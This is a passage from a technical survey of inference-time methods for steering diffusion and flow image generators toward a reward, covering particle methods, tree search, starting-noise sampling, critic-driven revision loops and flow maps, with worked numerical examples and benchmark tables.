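With enough particles, the weights also correct the errors of the denoiser approximation. In the purple-car example, a noisy image might receive a weight of exp(4/α) because its average looks purple. If the car turns out red, the score falls from 4 to 0, and a weight of exp(−4/α) cancels the earlier one. As the number of particles goes to infinity, the results converge to the tilted distribution. With only four particles, the sampler may drop the better candidates before the score falls.

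Soft value-based decoding in diffusion models (SVDD), from 2024, uses no gradients, so the reward can come from a program that counts cups. At each step it draws several possible next images from the base model, keeps one and continues from there. The paper recommends setting the temperature to zero, so that the sampler always keeps the highest-scoring candidate. This amounts to best-of-N at every step. But all the finished images from one run descend from the single candidate kept at each step, which reduces variety.

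Yeh, Lee and Chen (2024), in *Training-Free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons*, combine the candidates instead of choosing among them. At each step, their method, Demon, draws K random noises. It tries each one, follows the ODE to a finished image and scores the result. The main version then gives noise k the weight

tanh((its reward − the average reward)/τ)

where τ controls how sharply the weights respond to reward. A noise with an above-average reward gets a positive weight, and one with a below-average reward gets a negative weight, so Demon learns something from the bad candidates too. It adds up the weighted noises, rescales the sum to the usual length of Gaussian noise and uses it for the real step. Yeh and colleagues prove that this raises the reward if the one ODE ending has the same reward as the average over the SDE endings, which they show to be roughly true when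 the reward has little curvature.

With 16 noises at each of 16 steps, Demon needs 256 trial completions. This took 5 minutes on an Nvidia RTX 3090 and gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 an average LAION aesthetic score of 6.72. Replacing the ODE with a consistency model, a network that produces a finished image much faster, allowed 64 steps in the same time and raised the score to 7.27. Best-of-N reached only about 6.5 after more than 10 minutes and 800 scored images. None of these scores takes the prompt into account.

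### Feynman–Kac steering

Singhal and colleagues put these methods into one framework, Feynman–Kac steering, which takes its name from a formula for reweighting random paths. At each time t, the sampler multiplies a particle's weight by a positive number G_t, called a potential. A potential may depend on everything that has happened to the particle so far, and the potentials along any complete path must satisfy

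G_T × G_{T−1} × … × G_0 = exp(r(x_0)/α)

Any potentials that meet this condition lead to the tilted distribution, because their product reweights each path exactly as the optimal steered steps do. The choice of potentials affects only how many particles the sampler needs to approximate that distribution closely.

The researchers compare three choices. The difference potential is the weight used in the four-particle example. The max potential uses the highest score a particle has had so far, and the sum potential adds up all its scores. With max and sum, the final potential divides out the earlier ones. For a path whose scores at three checks are 0.5, 1.2 and 0.9, and whose finished image has a reward of 1.5, the potentials at α = 1 are:

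| Potential | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | End | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | e^0.5 | e^0.7 | e^−0.3 | e^0.6 | e^1.5 |
| Max | e^0.5 | e^1.2 | e^1.2 | e^−1.4 | e^1.5 |
| Sum | e^0.5 | e^1.7 | e^2.6 | e^−3.3 | e^1.5 |

The max and sum potentials increase a particle's weight for the same good score again at every later check, then remove the excess at the end. By then the sampler has already dropped the other particles, so in practice both select more aggressively than the difference potential.

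Their procedure for images has five steps:

1. Start k particles from random noise.
2. Run the first 20 of 100 denoising steps on each one, using the base model with fresh noise.
3. Apply ImageReward to each particle's average image and compute the potentials.
4. Resample k particles.
5. Repeat after 40, 60 and 80 steps and at the end, then return the image with the highest reward.

A particle changes little in one step, so the sampler checks only every 20 steps. This saves time and lets copies diverge between checks. If the sampler uses a gradient to propose steps, it also applies TDS's correction. Best-of-N uses the same particles but sets every potential before the end to 1.

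Averaged over all four particles, Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.616 on GenEval with the max potential, 0.578 with the difference and 0.569 with the sum. Singhal and colleagues point out that ImageReward has a ceiling of about 2. A particle that reaches this ceiling early can't improve further, so the difference potential no longer raises its weight.

The scores matter at least as much. In a test on ImageNet classes with four particles, the target class had an average probability of 0.59 when the sampler used the denoiser approximation with the difference potential. A classifier trained on noisy images raised this to 0.88.

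A sampler can also score a particle by running several trial completions. If the rewards vary widely, the designer has to choose how the score treats risk. Suppose every completion of one particle has a reward of 1, while each completion of another has a 20% chance of a reward of 3 and otherwise gets 0. At α = 1, the value function gives the risky particle 1.57 and the safe one 1, although the risky one has an average reward of only 0.6. This suits a user who will keep the best of many images. For a user who will see every image, Singhal and colleagues suggest a risk-averse score, such as the 10th percentile of the possible rewards, which favors the safe particle.

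### Three particles against a larger model

In the best-known result from Feynman–Kac steering, Stable Diffusion 2.1 (0.8 billion parameters) with three particles beat, on GenEval, an SDXL model (2.6 billion parameters) fine-tuned with Diffusion-DPO. The sampler scored the particles with ImageReward but did not use its gradient.

| Model | Sampling | GenEval | ImageReward | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
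| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | One image | 0.510 | 0.372 | 0.253 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Three particles | 0.599 | 0.864 | 0.265 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Best-of-4 | 0.617 | 0.888 | 0.263 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Four particles | 0.629 | 1.006 | 0.268 |
| Tuned SDXL | One image | 0.581 | 0.859 | 0.296 |
| Tuned SDXL | Four particles | 0.676 | 1.198 | 0.317 |

This is good evidence that extra computation during sampling can make up for a smaller model on prompts about counts, colors and positions. It is weak evidence that steering beats fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model was limited to one sample. Even then, the fine-tuned model scored clearly higher on HPS, which was not used for selection in either case. When it too was run with particles, four of them, it scored well above the small model on all three measures.

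Most of the small model's gain also came from generating several images and keeping the best one. On GenEval, best-of-4 added 0.107 points, while using four particles and dropping weak ones midway added 0.119.

The claim that steering is faster depends on the hardware. Four particles took 9.1 seconds when spread over two A100 GPUs, compared with 11.5 seconds for one SDXL image on a single GPU. On one GPU, the four particles took 17.4 seconds.

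On Stable Diffusion 1.5, four particles without gradients reached an ImageReward of 0.898 in 8.1 seconds, while guidance by ImageReward's gradient reached only 0.668 in 20 seconds. Combining the two raised the score to 1.290 but took 55 seconds.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, reran the comparison with best-of-N on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and got a different answer:

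| Method | Denoising runs | ImageReward | GenEval | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 4 | 0.750 | 0.599 | 0.267 |
| Feynman–Kac steering | 4 | 0.718 | 0.553 | 0.261 |
| Best-of-N | 8 | 0.945 | 0.670 | 0.276 |
| Feynman–Kac steering | 8 | 0.930 | 0.630 | 0.270 |
| Trust-region method | 8 | 0.979 | 0.601 | 0.270 |

Here best-of-N beat Feynman–Kac steering on every measure. In Singhal and colleagues' tests of the same model, best-of-4 scored 0.737 on ImageReward and steering with four particles scored 0.898. The best-of-4 scores from the two sets of tests are nearly equal, so the discrepancy is in the steered runs, possibly because they used different potentials. Steering can't be assumed to beat best-of-N on ordinary prompts with a handful of particles, because the result is too sensitive to such settings.

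The last row of the table is Wang and colleagues' own method, which is designed to improve the proposals. Ordinary particles follow the base model and get their weights afterwards, so when good paths are rare, most particles end up in poor regions. Wang and colleagues train a small network to push each step toward more promising images. The ideal push would come from exp(v_t/α), where v_t is the value function. Every path would then have the same remaining weight, so the sampler would have nothing left to correct.

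The network learns from the particles' paths, giving more emphasis to those with higher weights. If one path had nearly all the weight, the network would learn to copy it, so the method raises the weights to a power between 0 and 1 before training. At a power of 0.5, for example, weights of 100 and 1 become 10 and 1. The method picks the power that keeps the new distribution of paths within a fixed KL divergence of the current one, a limit called a trust region.

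With two rounds of four particles, the method had the highest ImageReward but scored below best-of-8 on GenEval and HPS. Its advantage is therefore limited to the score it optimized. The comparison also matches only the number of denoising runs and doesn't count the computation used to train the network.

### When one particle takes over

Resampling can leave a user with four near-copies of the same picture, and a lower temperature makes this more likely. In the four-particle example, particle D fills all four places in 11% of rounds at α = 1, 48% at α = 0.5, and almost all rounds at α = 0.1, the temperature used in Singhal and colleagues' main tests.

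Variety here is the average squared distance between the particles' CLIP embeddings. On Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the difference potential, it fell from 0.295 for independent images to 0.106 at α = 0.1, while the average GenEval score rose from 0.510 to 0.578. At α = 0.5, variety was 0.221 and GenEval 0.559, which kept about 70% of the gain and lost much less variety.

A sampler can also skip resampling while the weights are still fairly even. The usual test is the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared probabilities. For four particles it ranges from 1, when one particle has all the weight, to 4, when the weights are equal. The first round above has an effective sample size of 2.5, so with a threshold of 2 the sampler would carry the weights forward without dropping any particles. At α = 0.5 the effective sample size is 1.4, so the sampler would resample.

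*Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* pulls particles toward the best one instead of copying it. At several points during denoising, it finds the particle whose clean estimate has the highest reward and adds (D_best − D_i)/σ_t² to the score of each other particle i, where D_best is the best particle's clean estimate, D_i is particle i's, and σ_t is the noise level. By Tweedie's formula, this shifts particle i's clean estimate to D_best for that step. But each particle keeps its own noise, and the example images show more varied layouts than those from SMC. The added term requires no extra runs of the denoising network.

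The method came first in 29 of 36 comparisons with SMC and best-of-N. It also scored 1.3 times as high on ImageReward as a recent method that guides with sampled images, and ran 1.6 times as fast. The speedup is more informative, because a ratio of ImageReward scores means little.

### Over-optimization

Selecting particles can exploit a faulty reward as easily as following its gradient can, but random proposals from the base model and an explicit temperature both limit this exploitation. *Inference-Time Scaling for Flow Models via Stochastic Generation and Rollover Budget Forcing* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) used the LAION aesthetic score to steer FLUX on 45 animal prompts and measured ImageReward separately. DPS alone raised the aesthetic score from 5.80 to 6.44 but lowered ImageReward from 0.99 to 0.61. Adding SVDD's selection raised the aesthetic score to 6.89 and ImageReward to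 1.08. The selection used only the aesthetic score, so the higher ImageReward suggests that the pictures themselves had improved.

DAS (Diffusion Alignment as Sampling), from 2025, is a version of TDS designed to prevent over-optimization. It uses tempering, which multiplies the reward by a factor that rises to 1 during denoising. Early scores, which come from blurry averages, therefore have little effect. The target also changes gradually, so particles are less likely to be far from it when the full reward applies. The final target is still the tilted distribution.

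How well tempering works depends on the task. *Ψ-Sampler* (Yoon, Min and colleagues, 2025) compared DAS with TDS on FLUX. DAS had a slightly higher aesthetic score (6.94 against 6.85) with no loss in ImageReward, and a lower error in counting objects (1.15 against 1.80). DAS did worse at placing objects inside given boxes, with an average overlap of 0.36 against 0.42.

### Better starting particles

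Resampling can only copy particles that already exist. If none of the starting noises leads toward an image of 82 blueberries, dropping the worst ones won't help much. Starting noise matters most for models trained to generate images in a few steps, because their first estimate of the clean image is already fairly sharp.

Yoon and colleagues therefore spend half of the computation on choosing the starting noise. They want noises distributed as p(x_T) exp(r(D(x_T))/α), the Gaussian reweighted by the reward of the first clean estimate. Their method, Ψ-Sampler, reaches this distribution through a chain of small changes. From the current noise x, it proposes

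x′ = ρx + √(1 − ρ²) (z + (√h/2) ∇r(D(x))/α)

where z is fresh Gaussian noise, h is the step size and ρ = (1 − h/4)/(1 + h/4). It then accepts or rejects x′ by a rule that makes the chain settle into the right distribution.

At h = 0.5, ρ is 0.78 and the factor √(1 − ρ²) is 0.63. Their squares add to 1, so without a reward the proposal would remain ordinary Gaussian noise and the rule would always accept it. Because FLUX's noise has 65,536 numbers, standard methods that lack this property have to take tiny steps to avoid constant rejection. Ψ-Sampler needs the reward's gradient, so the reward can be a neural network trained to count but not a counting program.

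Better starting particles raised the average overlap with the boxes from 0.42 with TDS to 0.47 and cut the counting error used for steering by more than half. A separate counting network found the right number of objects in 32.5% of the images, up from 27.5% with TDS. Drawing many random noises and keeping the best few reduced the steering error nearly as much, but only 12.5% of those images had the right count.

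Oh, Kim and Lee (2026) found that this approach can get stuck because the chain moves in small steps. If a layout has two of four objects in place, reaching a better one may mean passing through worse ones, which the chain nearly always rejects. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* addresses this by running four chains at once, with the reward divided by a different number in each. In one run the divisors were 1, 2, 4 and 8. The "hot" chains, with large divisors, barely respond to reward and explore widely, while the "cold" chain, with a divisor of 1, refines its current sample.

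Every few steps, neighboring chains may swap their noises. For chains with divisors T_1 < T_2 and rewards r_1 and r_2, the probability of a swap is

min(1, exp((1/T_1 − 1/T_2)(r_2 − r_1)/α))

The swap always happens if the hotter chain has found a higher reward. With divisors of 1 and 2 and α = 1, it still happens 82% of the time when the hotter chain's reward is 0.4 lower. High-reward samples therefore tend to move to the cold chain, which supplies the starting particles for SMC.

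The table gives the counting error that each method was trying to reduce. The two papers used different prompts.

| Method | Yoon and colleagues | Oh and colleagues, simple prompts | Oh and colleagues, complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDS | 1.80 | 1.31 | 3.25 |
| DAS | 1.15 | 0.90 | 3.11 |
| Ψ-Sampler | 0.85 | 0.64 | 4.18 |
| Parallel tempering | n/a | 0.96 | 1.73 |

Ψ-Sampler did best on simple prompts but worse than TDS on complex ones, which fits the idea that its chains get stuck. On complex prompts, running four independent chains and keeping the best gave an error of 2.46. Parallel tempering's error was lower, so the swaps helped beyond the extra chains. But each column of results from Oh and colleagues covers only 30 prompts. For complex layouts, average overlap was essentially the same for parallel tempering (0.266) and the four independent chains (0.265).

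### Randomness and budgets in flow models

Flow models normally follow an ODE, under which copies of a particle would never diverge, so Kim and colleagues switch to an SDE. In a backward step of length Δ, the sampler adds fresh noise with standard deviation g√Δ and a push of g²Δ/2 along the score. The push cancels the spread that the noise adds, so in principle g can take any value.

They also replace the straight-line noising schedule with one from diffusion models. This requires only rescaling the noisy image and the time before each call to the network, without retraining. The new schedule leaves more noise in the image at a given time, so the candidates differ more from one another.

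The search method Rollover Budget Forcing decides how many candidates to try at each step. With 500 network runs and 10 denoising steps, each step starts with a quota of 50. The sampler tries candidates one at a time and moves on as soon as one scores higher than the current image. If the twelfth candidate succeeds, the 38 unused runs roll over and the next step has 88. If none succeeds, the sampler takes the best one it tried. Like SVDD, the method searches greedily for high reward and does not sample from the tilted distribution.

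Kim and colleagues tested it on 100 prompts that specify numbers of objects, using an object detector's counts as the reward. These are the shares of images in which every count was right:

| Network runs | Best-of-N | Rollover Budget Forcing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| 300 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| 500 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.59 | 0.88 |

Best-of-N nearly stops improving after 300 runs, while the step-by-step search continues to gain. This is the clearest case for selecting midway, and it comes from a task where good images are rare and a budget far larger than four particles. However, the same detector was used to guide the search and score the counts, so some of the gain may come from images that score well without having the right count. On VQAScore, which was not used in the search, the step-by-step search led only slightly at 1,000 runs, 0.777 to 0.759.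 A budget of 500 runs took more than 13 minutes per image on an Nvidia RTX A6000.

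## From 2025: search with automatic checkers, and revising the image

Taking more denoising steps is the simplest way to use extra computation on an image, but the gains flatten after a few dozen steps. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that scores keep rising when the extra computation is used to search for better noise. Best-of-N and particle methods already searched this way. Ma and colleagues borrowed a framework from language-model research that separates the verifier, which scores candidates, from the algorithm that searches for them, and they tested different combinations of the two.

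### Searching the noise without gradients

They measured computation by the number of function evaluations (NFE), where one evaluation is one run of the denoising network. This leaves out the verifier's running time. They compared three algorithms:

- Random search is best-of-N, with a new starting noise for each image.
- Zero-order search starts from one random noise, generates images from a few others at a fixed distance from it, moves to the best and repeats. The comparisons suggest which direction is uphill, so it needs no gradient.
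- Search over paths denoises several images partway and makes several copies of each. It adds fresh noise to the copies, denoises them slightly further than before, keeps those with the best clean estimates and repeats.

On ImageNet, random search with a classifier as the verifier raised the Inception Score but made the images much less varied, a problem Ma and colleagues call verifier hacking. The classifier scores one image at a time, so its scores don't reward variety. The other two algorithms lost less variety because they stay close to where they started. Following the classifier's exact gradient took more computation than zero-order search but had no significant advantage over it.

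The tests on text prompts used FLUX.1-dev with 30 denoising steps and the 200 prompts of DrawBench. The search budget was 2,880 evaluations per prompt, enough for 96 images. These are the results for random search. The last column is a grade out of 100 from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was not used in the search.

| Verifier | Aesthetic score | CLIP score | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
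| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIP | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| All three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

The search in the last row ranks the candidates by each score and picks the one with the best average rank. Searching with the aesthetic predictor lowered the CLIP score, and vice versa, but the losses were small because every candidate still came from the unchanged base model. With all three verifiers, zero-order search, the simplest algorithm, did best, with a grade of 87.3 compared with 86.8 for search over paths.

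The choice of verifier mattered more on T2I-CompBench, which tests whether a picture matches its prompt. Searching with the aesthetic predictor lowered the texture score from 0.629 to 0.583, while ImageReward raised it to 0.736. ImageReward alone beat all three verifiers combined in every category, probably because the aesthetic predictor was one of the three. A verifier that helps with general quality can therefore be a poor choice for a narrower task.

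Search also let a smaller model outscore a larger one. With search, PixArt-Σ got a grade of 85.6 using about 9% of the computation that FLUX uses for one image, while FLUX without search got 84.3. On ImageNet, however, search could not make up the difference when the smaller model started far behind.

### Branching and backtracking

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search*, treat denoising as a tree. Each half-finished image is a node, and its possible next steps are branches. Their breadth-first search develops many images side by side, as particle methods do, but it assigns copies by rounding instead of by lottery. If K is the number of images and f is the verifier's score for the clean estimate, image k gets

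copies_k = round(K f_k^τ / Σ_j f_j^τ)

If four images score 1, 3, 6 and 10, the search keeps 0, 1, 1 and 2 copies of them, respectively, at τ = 1. At τ = 2 it keeps 0, 0, 1 and 3, so a higher τ concentrates the search on the highest-scoring image. Copies of an image stay identical under an ODE sampler, so a second version of the method keeps at most one copy of each. This leaves three images in the example at τ = 1, and the search can start with more images for the same computation.

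Depth-first search develops one image at a time. If the image's score falls below the threshold for that stage, the sampler adds noise to return to an earlier stage and tries again. Difficult prompts trigger more backtracking, so they automatically get more computation. Zhang and colleagues report that their tree searches consistently used computation more efficiently than best-of-N for image generation. This advantage probably depends on the settings, since Wang and colleagues found that best-of-N outperformed Feynman–Kac steering when little computation was available.

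When the verifier is differentiable, Zhang and colleagues add a local search that uses its gradient. They also help explain why Universal Guidance works better when it repeats each denoising step with fresh noise. They prove that, in the limit of infinitely many denoising steps, this repetition is equivalent to Langevin dynamics, a standard sampling method that combines small uphill moves with random ones. It follows a sequence of distributions that ends at the base distribution multiplied by f^λ. If f = exp(r), this is the tilted distribution at α = 1/λ.

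Tree search is more common for video than for images. According to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026), best-of-N dominates for images, while video methods often score partial sequences of frames and drop the incoherent ones before errors spread. *Video-T1* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows examples in which search made videos better and more consistent with their prompts. Physical realism requires a verifier that judges motion, because a ball rolling uphill can look normal in each frame.

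### Checking an edit after six steps

Editing an existing picture also depends on the starting noise. Yu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Inference-Time Scaling via Early-Step Latent Verification for Image Editing*, describe three common failures: nothing changes, the wrong part of the picture changes, or the result has visible flaws. Their method, VeriLatent, looks for the first two after 6 of 28 denoising steps, when a decoded preview would still be too noisy to judge. It predicts the finished latent and compares it with the original picture's latent at each position i:

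change_i = 1 − cos(predicted_i, original_i)

The positions with large changes form a mask that shows where the edit will appear. A vision-language model scores how well this mask, overlaid on the original picture, fits the instruction. For an instruction to make a plane take off, the mask should cover the plane. VeriLatent tries noises in batches, using both the original instruction and reworded versions, until enough candidates pass. It then finishes those candidates and uses a vision-language model to choose among them.

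VeriLatent needed about 5.5 to 6 times fewer network runs than best-of-N. Stopping at 6 of 28 steps can cut the runs by at most a factor of 4.7 for the same number of noises, so part of the reduction presumably comes from ending the search early on easy edits.

The judge sometimes gave a high score to an empty mask, which would leave the image unchanged. Yu and colleagues fixed this by setting the score to zero whenever the mask is empty.

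### Looking at the picture and correcting it

Search can only find images the base model can produce, and sometimes all the candidates share the same mistake. *Reasoning with Image Generation* (2026) found that repeated generations varied on a spatial reasoning task but hardly at all on puzzles and scenes with partly hidden objects, so choosing among candidates would have helped little there.

Complex prompts can require many attempts even when the images do vary. If a prompt has eight requirements and the model meets each one independently with probability 0.7, only 6% of images meet all eight, and finding one takes 17 attempts on average. A typical image already meets five or six, so an editor that could fix one fault per round without disturbing the rest would need only two or three rounds.

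Loops that check an image and try to improve it date back to at least 2023, when Idea2Img used GPT-4V's feedback on each image to refine the prompt. GenArtist, from 2024, used specialized tools to build on its earlier images. Later researchers trained generators to revise their own work. *Is It the Agent or the Retry?* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) reports that Reflect-DiT, from 2025, raised SANA-1.0's GenEval score to 0.81, compared with 0.75 for best-of-20. It also cites ReflectionFlow, introduced in *From Reflection to Perfection* (Zhuo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which reached 0.91, compared with 0.85 for a search over 32 images. In *UniT*, Chen (2026) trained one model to generate, judge and revise. Its training examples averaged 3.6 rounds, but it used an average of 4.7 at test time.

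Other loops leave the weights unchanged. In *CountLoop*, by Mondal, Nag and colleagues, a vision-language model plans a layout, a second one critiques the resulting image, and the planner adjusts the layout. This reduced counting errors by up to 57%.

Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation*, use a general-purpose editor instead of layouts. Their loop has four steps:

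1. The generator makes an image from the prompt.
2. A verifier scores the image, and a vision-language model called the critic compares it with the prompt.
3. The critic decides whether to stop, continue from this image, return to the previous one or start again. Unless it stops, it also writes an instruction for the next attempt.
4. The editor or generator carries out the instruction, and the loop returns to step 2 until the critic stops or the budget runs out.

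The loop can also run in several parallel streams and return the image with the highest verifier score. Jaiswal and colleagues compared ways of dividing a fixed number of generator and editor calls, using Qwen-Image on prompts that combine five to seven concepts. The table shows the percentage of images that got everything right, which was 32.3% when only a single image was generated.

| Calls | All independent images | Two streams of revisions | One stream of revisions |
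|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41.1 | 41.3 | 48.4 |
| 8 | 44.8 | 57.6 | 60.0 |
| 16 | 52.1 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

Eight calls in one stream scored higher than sixteen independent images. The model that scored the final images was stronger than the critic and was not used in the loop, so the gain is unlikely to come only from fitting the images to the critic.

Revision helped more with complex prompts. With 16 calls, the success rate for one concept was 92.8% with independent images and 96.5% with two streams of revisions. For seven concepts, the rates were 49.6% and 66.5%. On T2I-CompBench, revision improved counting and spatial relations but hardly affected color or texture, which Qwen-Image already handled well. People preferred the revised images in 58.7% of comparisons.

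### When the critic makes a mistake

One of Jaiswal and colleagues' prompts was for a lively pink flamingo spreading its wings as it danced in a rainforest. The first image showed the bird grazing in a field, and the first edit moved it to a rainforest. The critic's next instruction was to make the flamingo more "animated", and the editor made the picture look like a cartoon. The critic detected this, returned to the previous image and gave an instruction to spread the wings instead, which worked.

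The loop recovered because the critic could see the damage. It may not recover when the critic misreads the picture in the same way every time. Suppose the prompt is "four red boats in a harbour, a lighthouse behind them, and a dog on the leftmost boat":

1. The first image has four boats and the lighthouse, but the dog is on the second boat.
2. The critic notices the dog but mistakes one boat's reflection for a fifth boat. It asks the editor to move the dog to the leftmost boat and remove a boat.
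3. The editor does both, leaving three boats.
4. The critic counts the three boats and a reflection, concludes that there are four, and stops.

A correct critic would have finished after one edit, but this one fixed the dog and made the count wrong. More rounds would not help, because the critic already rates the image as correct. A separate verifier might catch the mistake, but Jaiswal and colleagues used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as both critic and verifier in their main tests. In a smaller comparison of critics, the success rate was 69.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 74.0% with Gemini Pro and 66.3% with Qwen3-VL-32B.

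Xu and colleagues derive how much a bad checker costs in a simpler procedure, which draws new images until the checker accepts one. Let q be the probability that an image is correct, τ_1 the probability that the checker accepts a correct image, and τ_0 the probability that it accepts a wrong one. With unlimited attempts, the odds that the accepted image is correct are

q/(1 − q) × τ_1/τ_0

A checker that accepts 90% of correct images and 10% of wrong ones multiplies the odds that an image is correct by 9. If 70% of images are correct before checking, 95% of the accepted ones are correct. If only 10% are correct before checking, as might happen with a complex prompt, 50% of the accepted ones are. With a lenient checker that accepts 95% of correct images and 50% of wrong ones, these figures fall to 82% and 17%. More attempts can't improve them, because the search ends even when the checker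 accepts a wrong image.

These two checkers resemble real ones. On GenEval prompts, a small verifier trained for that kind of task accepted 5–15% of wrong images, while a general vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accepted 40–70%.

### Retrying or revising

Xu and colleagues used this procedure to find out how much elaborate systems gain from planning and how much from simply trying again. OctoT2I sends each prompt to one of several generators, GEMS plans and rewrites prompts with help from a memory of earlier tasks, and GenPilot searches over rewritten prompts. The researchers took the strongest generator each system used, kept the original prompt, and drew up to four or five images until the small verifier accepted one. These are the GenEval scores:

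| System | Generator alone | Full system | Plain retrying | Images used when retrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoT2I | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.962 | 1.3 |
| GEMS | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.827 | 2.0 |
| GenPilot | 0.658 | 0.696 | 0.818 | 2.3 |

The first two columns come from the systems' own papers. Plain retrying explains most of the gains on these short prompts, though it explains less of GEMS's gain when the general model was the checker. But OctoT2I reaches the same accuracy with about 2.5 times less computation by sending easy prompts to smaller generators.

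Results differed on GenEval 2, which has longer prompts: a single image from GEMS's generator scored 30.4, and retrying raised this only to 34.6. Even choosing the best of five images with the benchmark's own scorer gave 48.7, while GEMS reported 63.5. Xu and colleagues did not rerun GEMS, but differences in set-up are unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 15 points. Most of the gap probably comes from planning and rewriting the prompt.

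*How Should We Scale Visual Generation at Test Time?* (Pathak, December 2026) compared the main options: using more denoising steps, generating independent images, building a scene step by step, revising a finished image, and combining several of these. It used prompts from compositional benchmarks, including GenEval 2 and T2I-CoReBench, and considered accuracy, visual quality, waiting time, throughput and computing cost.

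Generating images independently remained competitive on simpler prompts and when a service has to produce many images quickly. Revision became more useful as prompts specified more objects, positions, numbers and relations. Hybrids of the two often gave the best accuracy for a fixed budget. This agrees with Jaiswal and colleagues' results, although the two papers share an author, Pathak.

Building a scene step by step was less reliable, even though language models benefit from reasoning that way. The first picture sets the field of view, layout and scale, and later edits have to work around them. If the first picture is a close-up of a teapot, there may be no room to add a table and six chairs.

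The best hybrid used Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo, with only 8 denoising steps, and a second model, Inkling 2 Mini. Qwen-Image-2.1 has just 7 billion parameters, as Martindale (2026) reports in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*, and anyone can download its weights. Qwen provides the Turbo version for both generating and editing images, so it can do both in a loop.

This combination followed prompts better than OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.6 (flare) on both GenEval 2 and T2I-CoReBench. On T2I-CoReBench it also matched Google's Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro, which had led that benchmark in early 2026. It also cost less per prompt than these models. These results don't show that the small model by itself is as good as the closed ones, or that its pictures look as good. Revision also helps closed models. In Jaiswal and colleagues' tests with seven concepts, it raised the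 original Nano Banana's success rate from 55.4% to 63.7% and GPT-Image-1's from 51.3% to 61.9%.

Which strategy is most efficient depends on what is measured. Several GPUs can generate independent images at the same time, while each revision has to wait for the previous one. Jaiswal and colleagues counted calls to the generator and editor but not to the critic. *Flash-BoN* (2026) instead sets a time limit that includes checking images and loading data. It fits in more candidates by making quick drafts that skip some of the network's layers or stop denoising early.

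A service can also save computation by choosing a strategy for each prompt. In a small test on Qwen-Image, Pathak found that this kept much of the hybrids' benefit with less computation on average. Revision was limited by how reliably the verifier found mistakes and the editor fixed them.

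## From 2025: models built to look ahead in one step

Particle methods and tree search both have to score images before they are finished. Using the denoiser's average image can give misleading scores, as with the purple car, and generating real endings takes too long. Testing 50 endings for every intermediate image of a 40-step sampler adds 39,000 denoising steps. If a network could produce an ending in one step, the same test would add only 1,950.

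Flow maps can make such jumps. An ordinary flow model predicts the velocity at x_t, which is enough for one small step. A flow map X also takes a target time s and predicts where the ODE would have carried the image by then:

X_{t,s}(x_t) = x_s

With s = 0, the output is a finished image. Developers usually train a flow map by distillation, teaching it to reproduce the results of an existing flow model. Holderrieth and colleagues use a training rule that says how the map's output must move as s changes: at each point, its velocity must match the one the existing model predicts there. A map that obeys this rule for every s has learned the whole path.

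A standard flow map still can't supply the value function, because it is deterministic. If a noisy image could become either a red car or a blue one, the map always returns the same one, say the red car. A reward model can score that picture properly, but the value function also depends on the blue car's reward.

### Drawing random endings

Diamond Maps, introduced by Holderrieth and colleagues, add the missing randomness in one of two ways. A Posterior Diamond Map is a new network that takes the noisy image x_t and random noise z and returns one clean image. Different draws of z give different clean images, and a perfectly trained map returns each one with its true probability given x_t.

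The network learns from GLASS Flows, a 2025 method that draws such endings from an ordinary flow model without further training. GLASS starts from z and gradually denoises it, treating the result so far and x_t as two noisy views of the same clean image. A suitable weighted average of the two views is equivalent to a single, less noisy image, which the existing denoiser can handle. If both views have the same amounts of image and noise, their average has half the noise variance for the same amount of image. GLASS needs several steps per ending, and the Diamond Map learns to do them in one.

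With K endings x_0^1 to x_0^K, the estimate of the value function is

v_t(x_t) ≈ α log[(1/K) Σ_k exp(r(x_0^k)/α)]

and the estimate of its gradient is

∇v_t(x_t) ≈ Σ_k w_k ∇r(x_0^k), where w_k = exp(r(x_0^k)/α) / Σ_j exp(r(x_0^j)/α)

Each gradient on the right-hand side is backpropagated through the map to x_t, so it measures how a small change to the noisy image would change the reward of the corresponding final image.

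Suppose that, at α = 1, the map generates three possible final images from a partly denoised image of a harbour. The last column shows how fast each image's reward would change if the sampler increased one value in x_t.

| Ending | Reward | exp(reward) | Weight | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Painting | 1 | 2.7 | 0.11 | −0.4 |
| Woodblock print | 3 | 20.1 | 0.84 | 0.5 |

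The average of the third column is 7.9, so the estimated value is log 7.9 = 2.07, well above the average reward of 1.33. The estimated gradient is 0.04 × 0.2 − 0.11 × 0.4 + 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.38, which comes almost entirely from the print. If the third ending had been another photograph, the value estimate would have been 0.45, so an estimate from three endings depends heavily on which endings are drawn. Estimates from a few endings are also biased.

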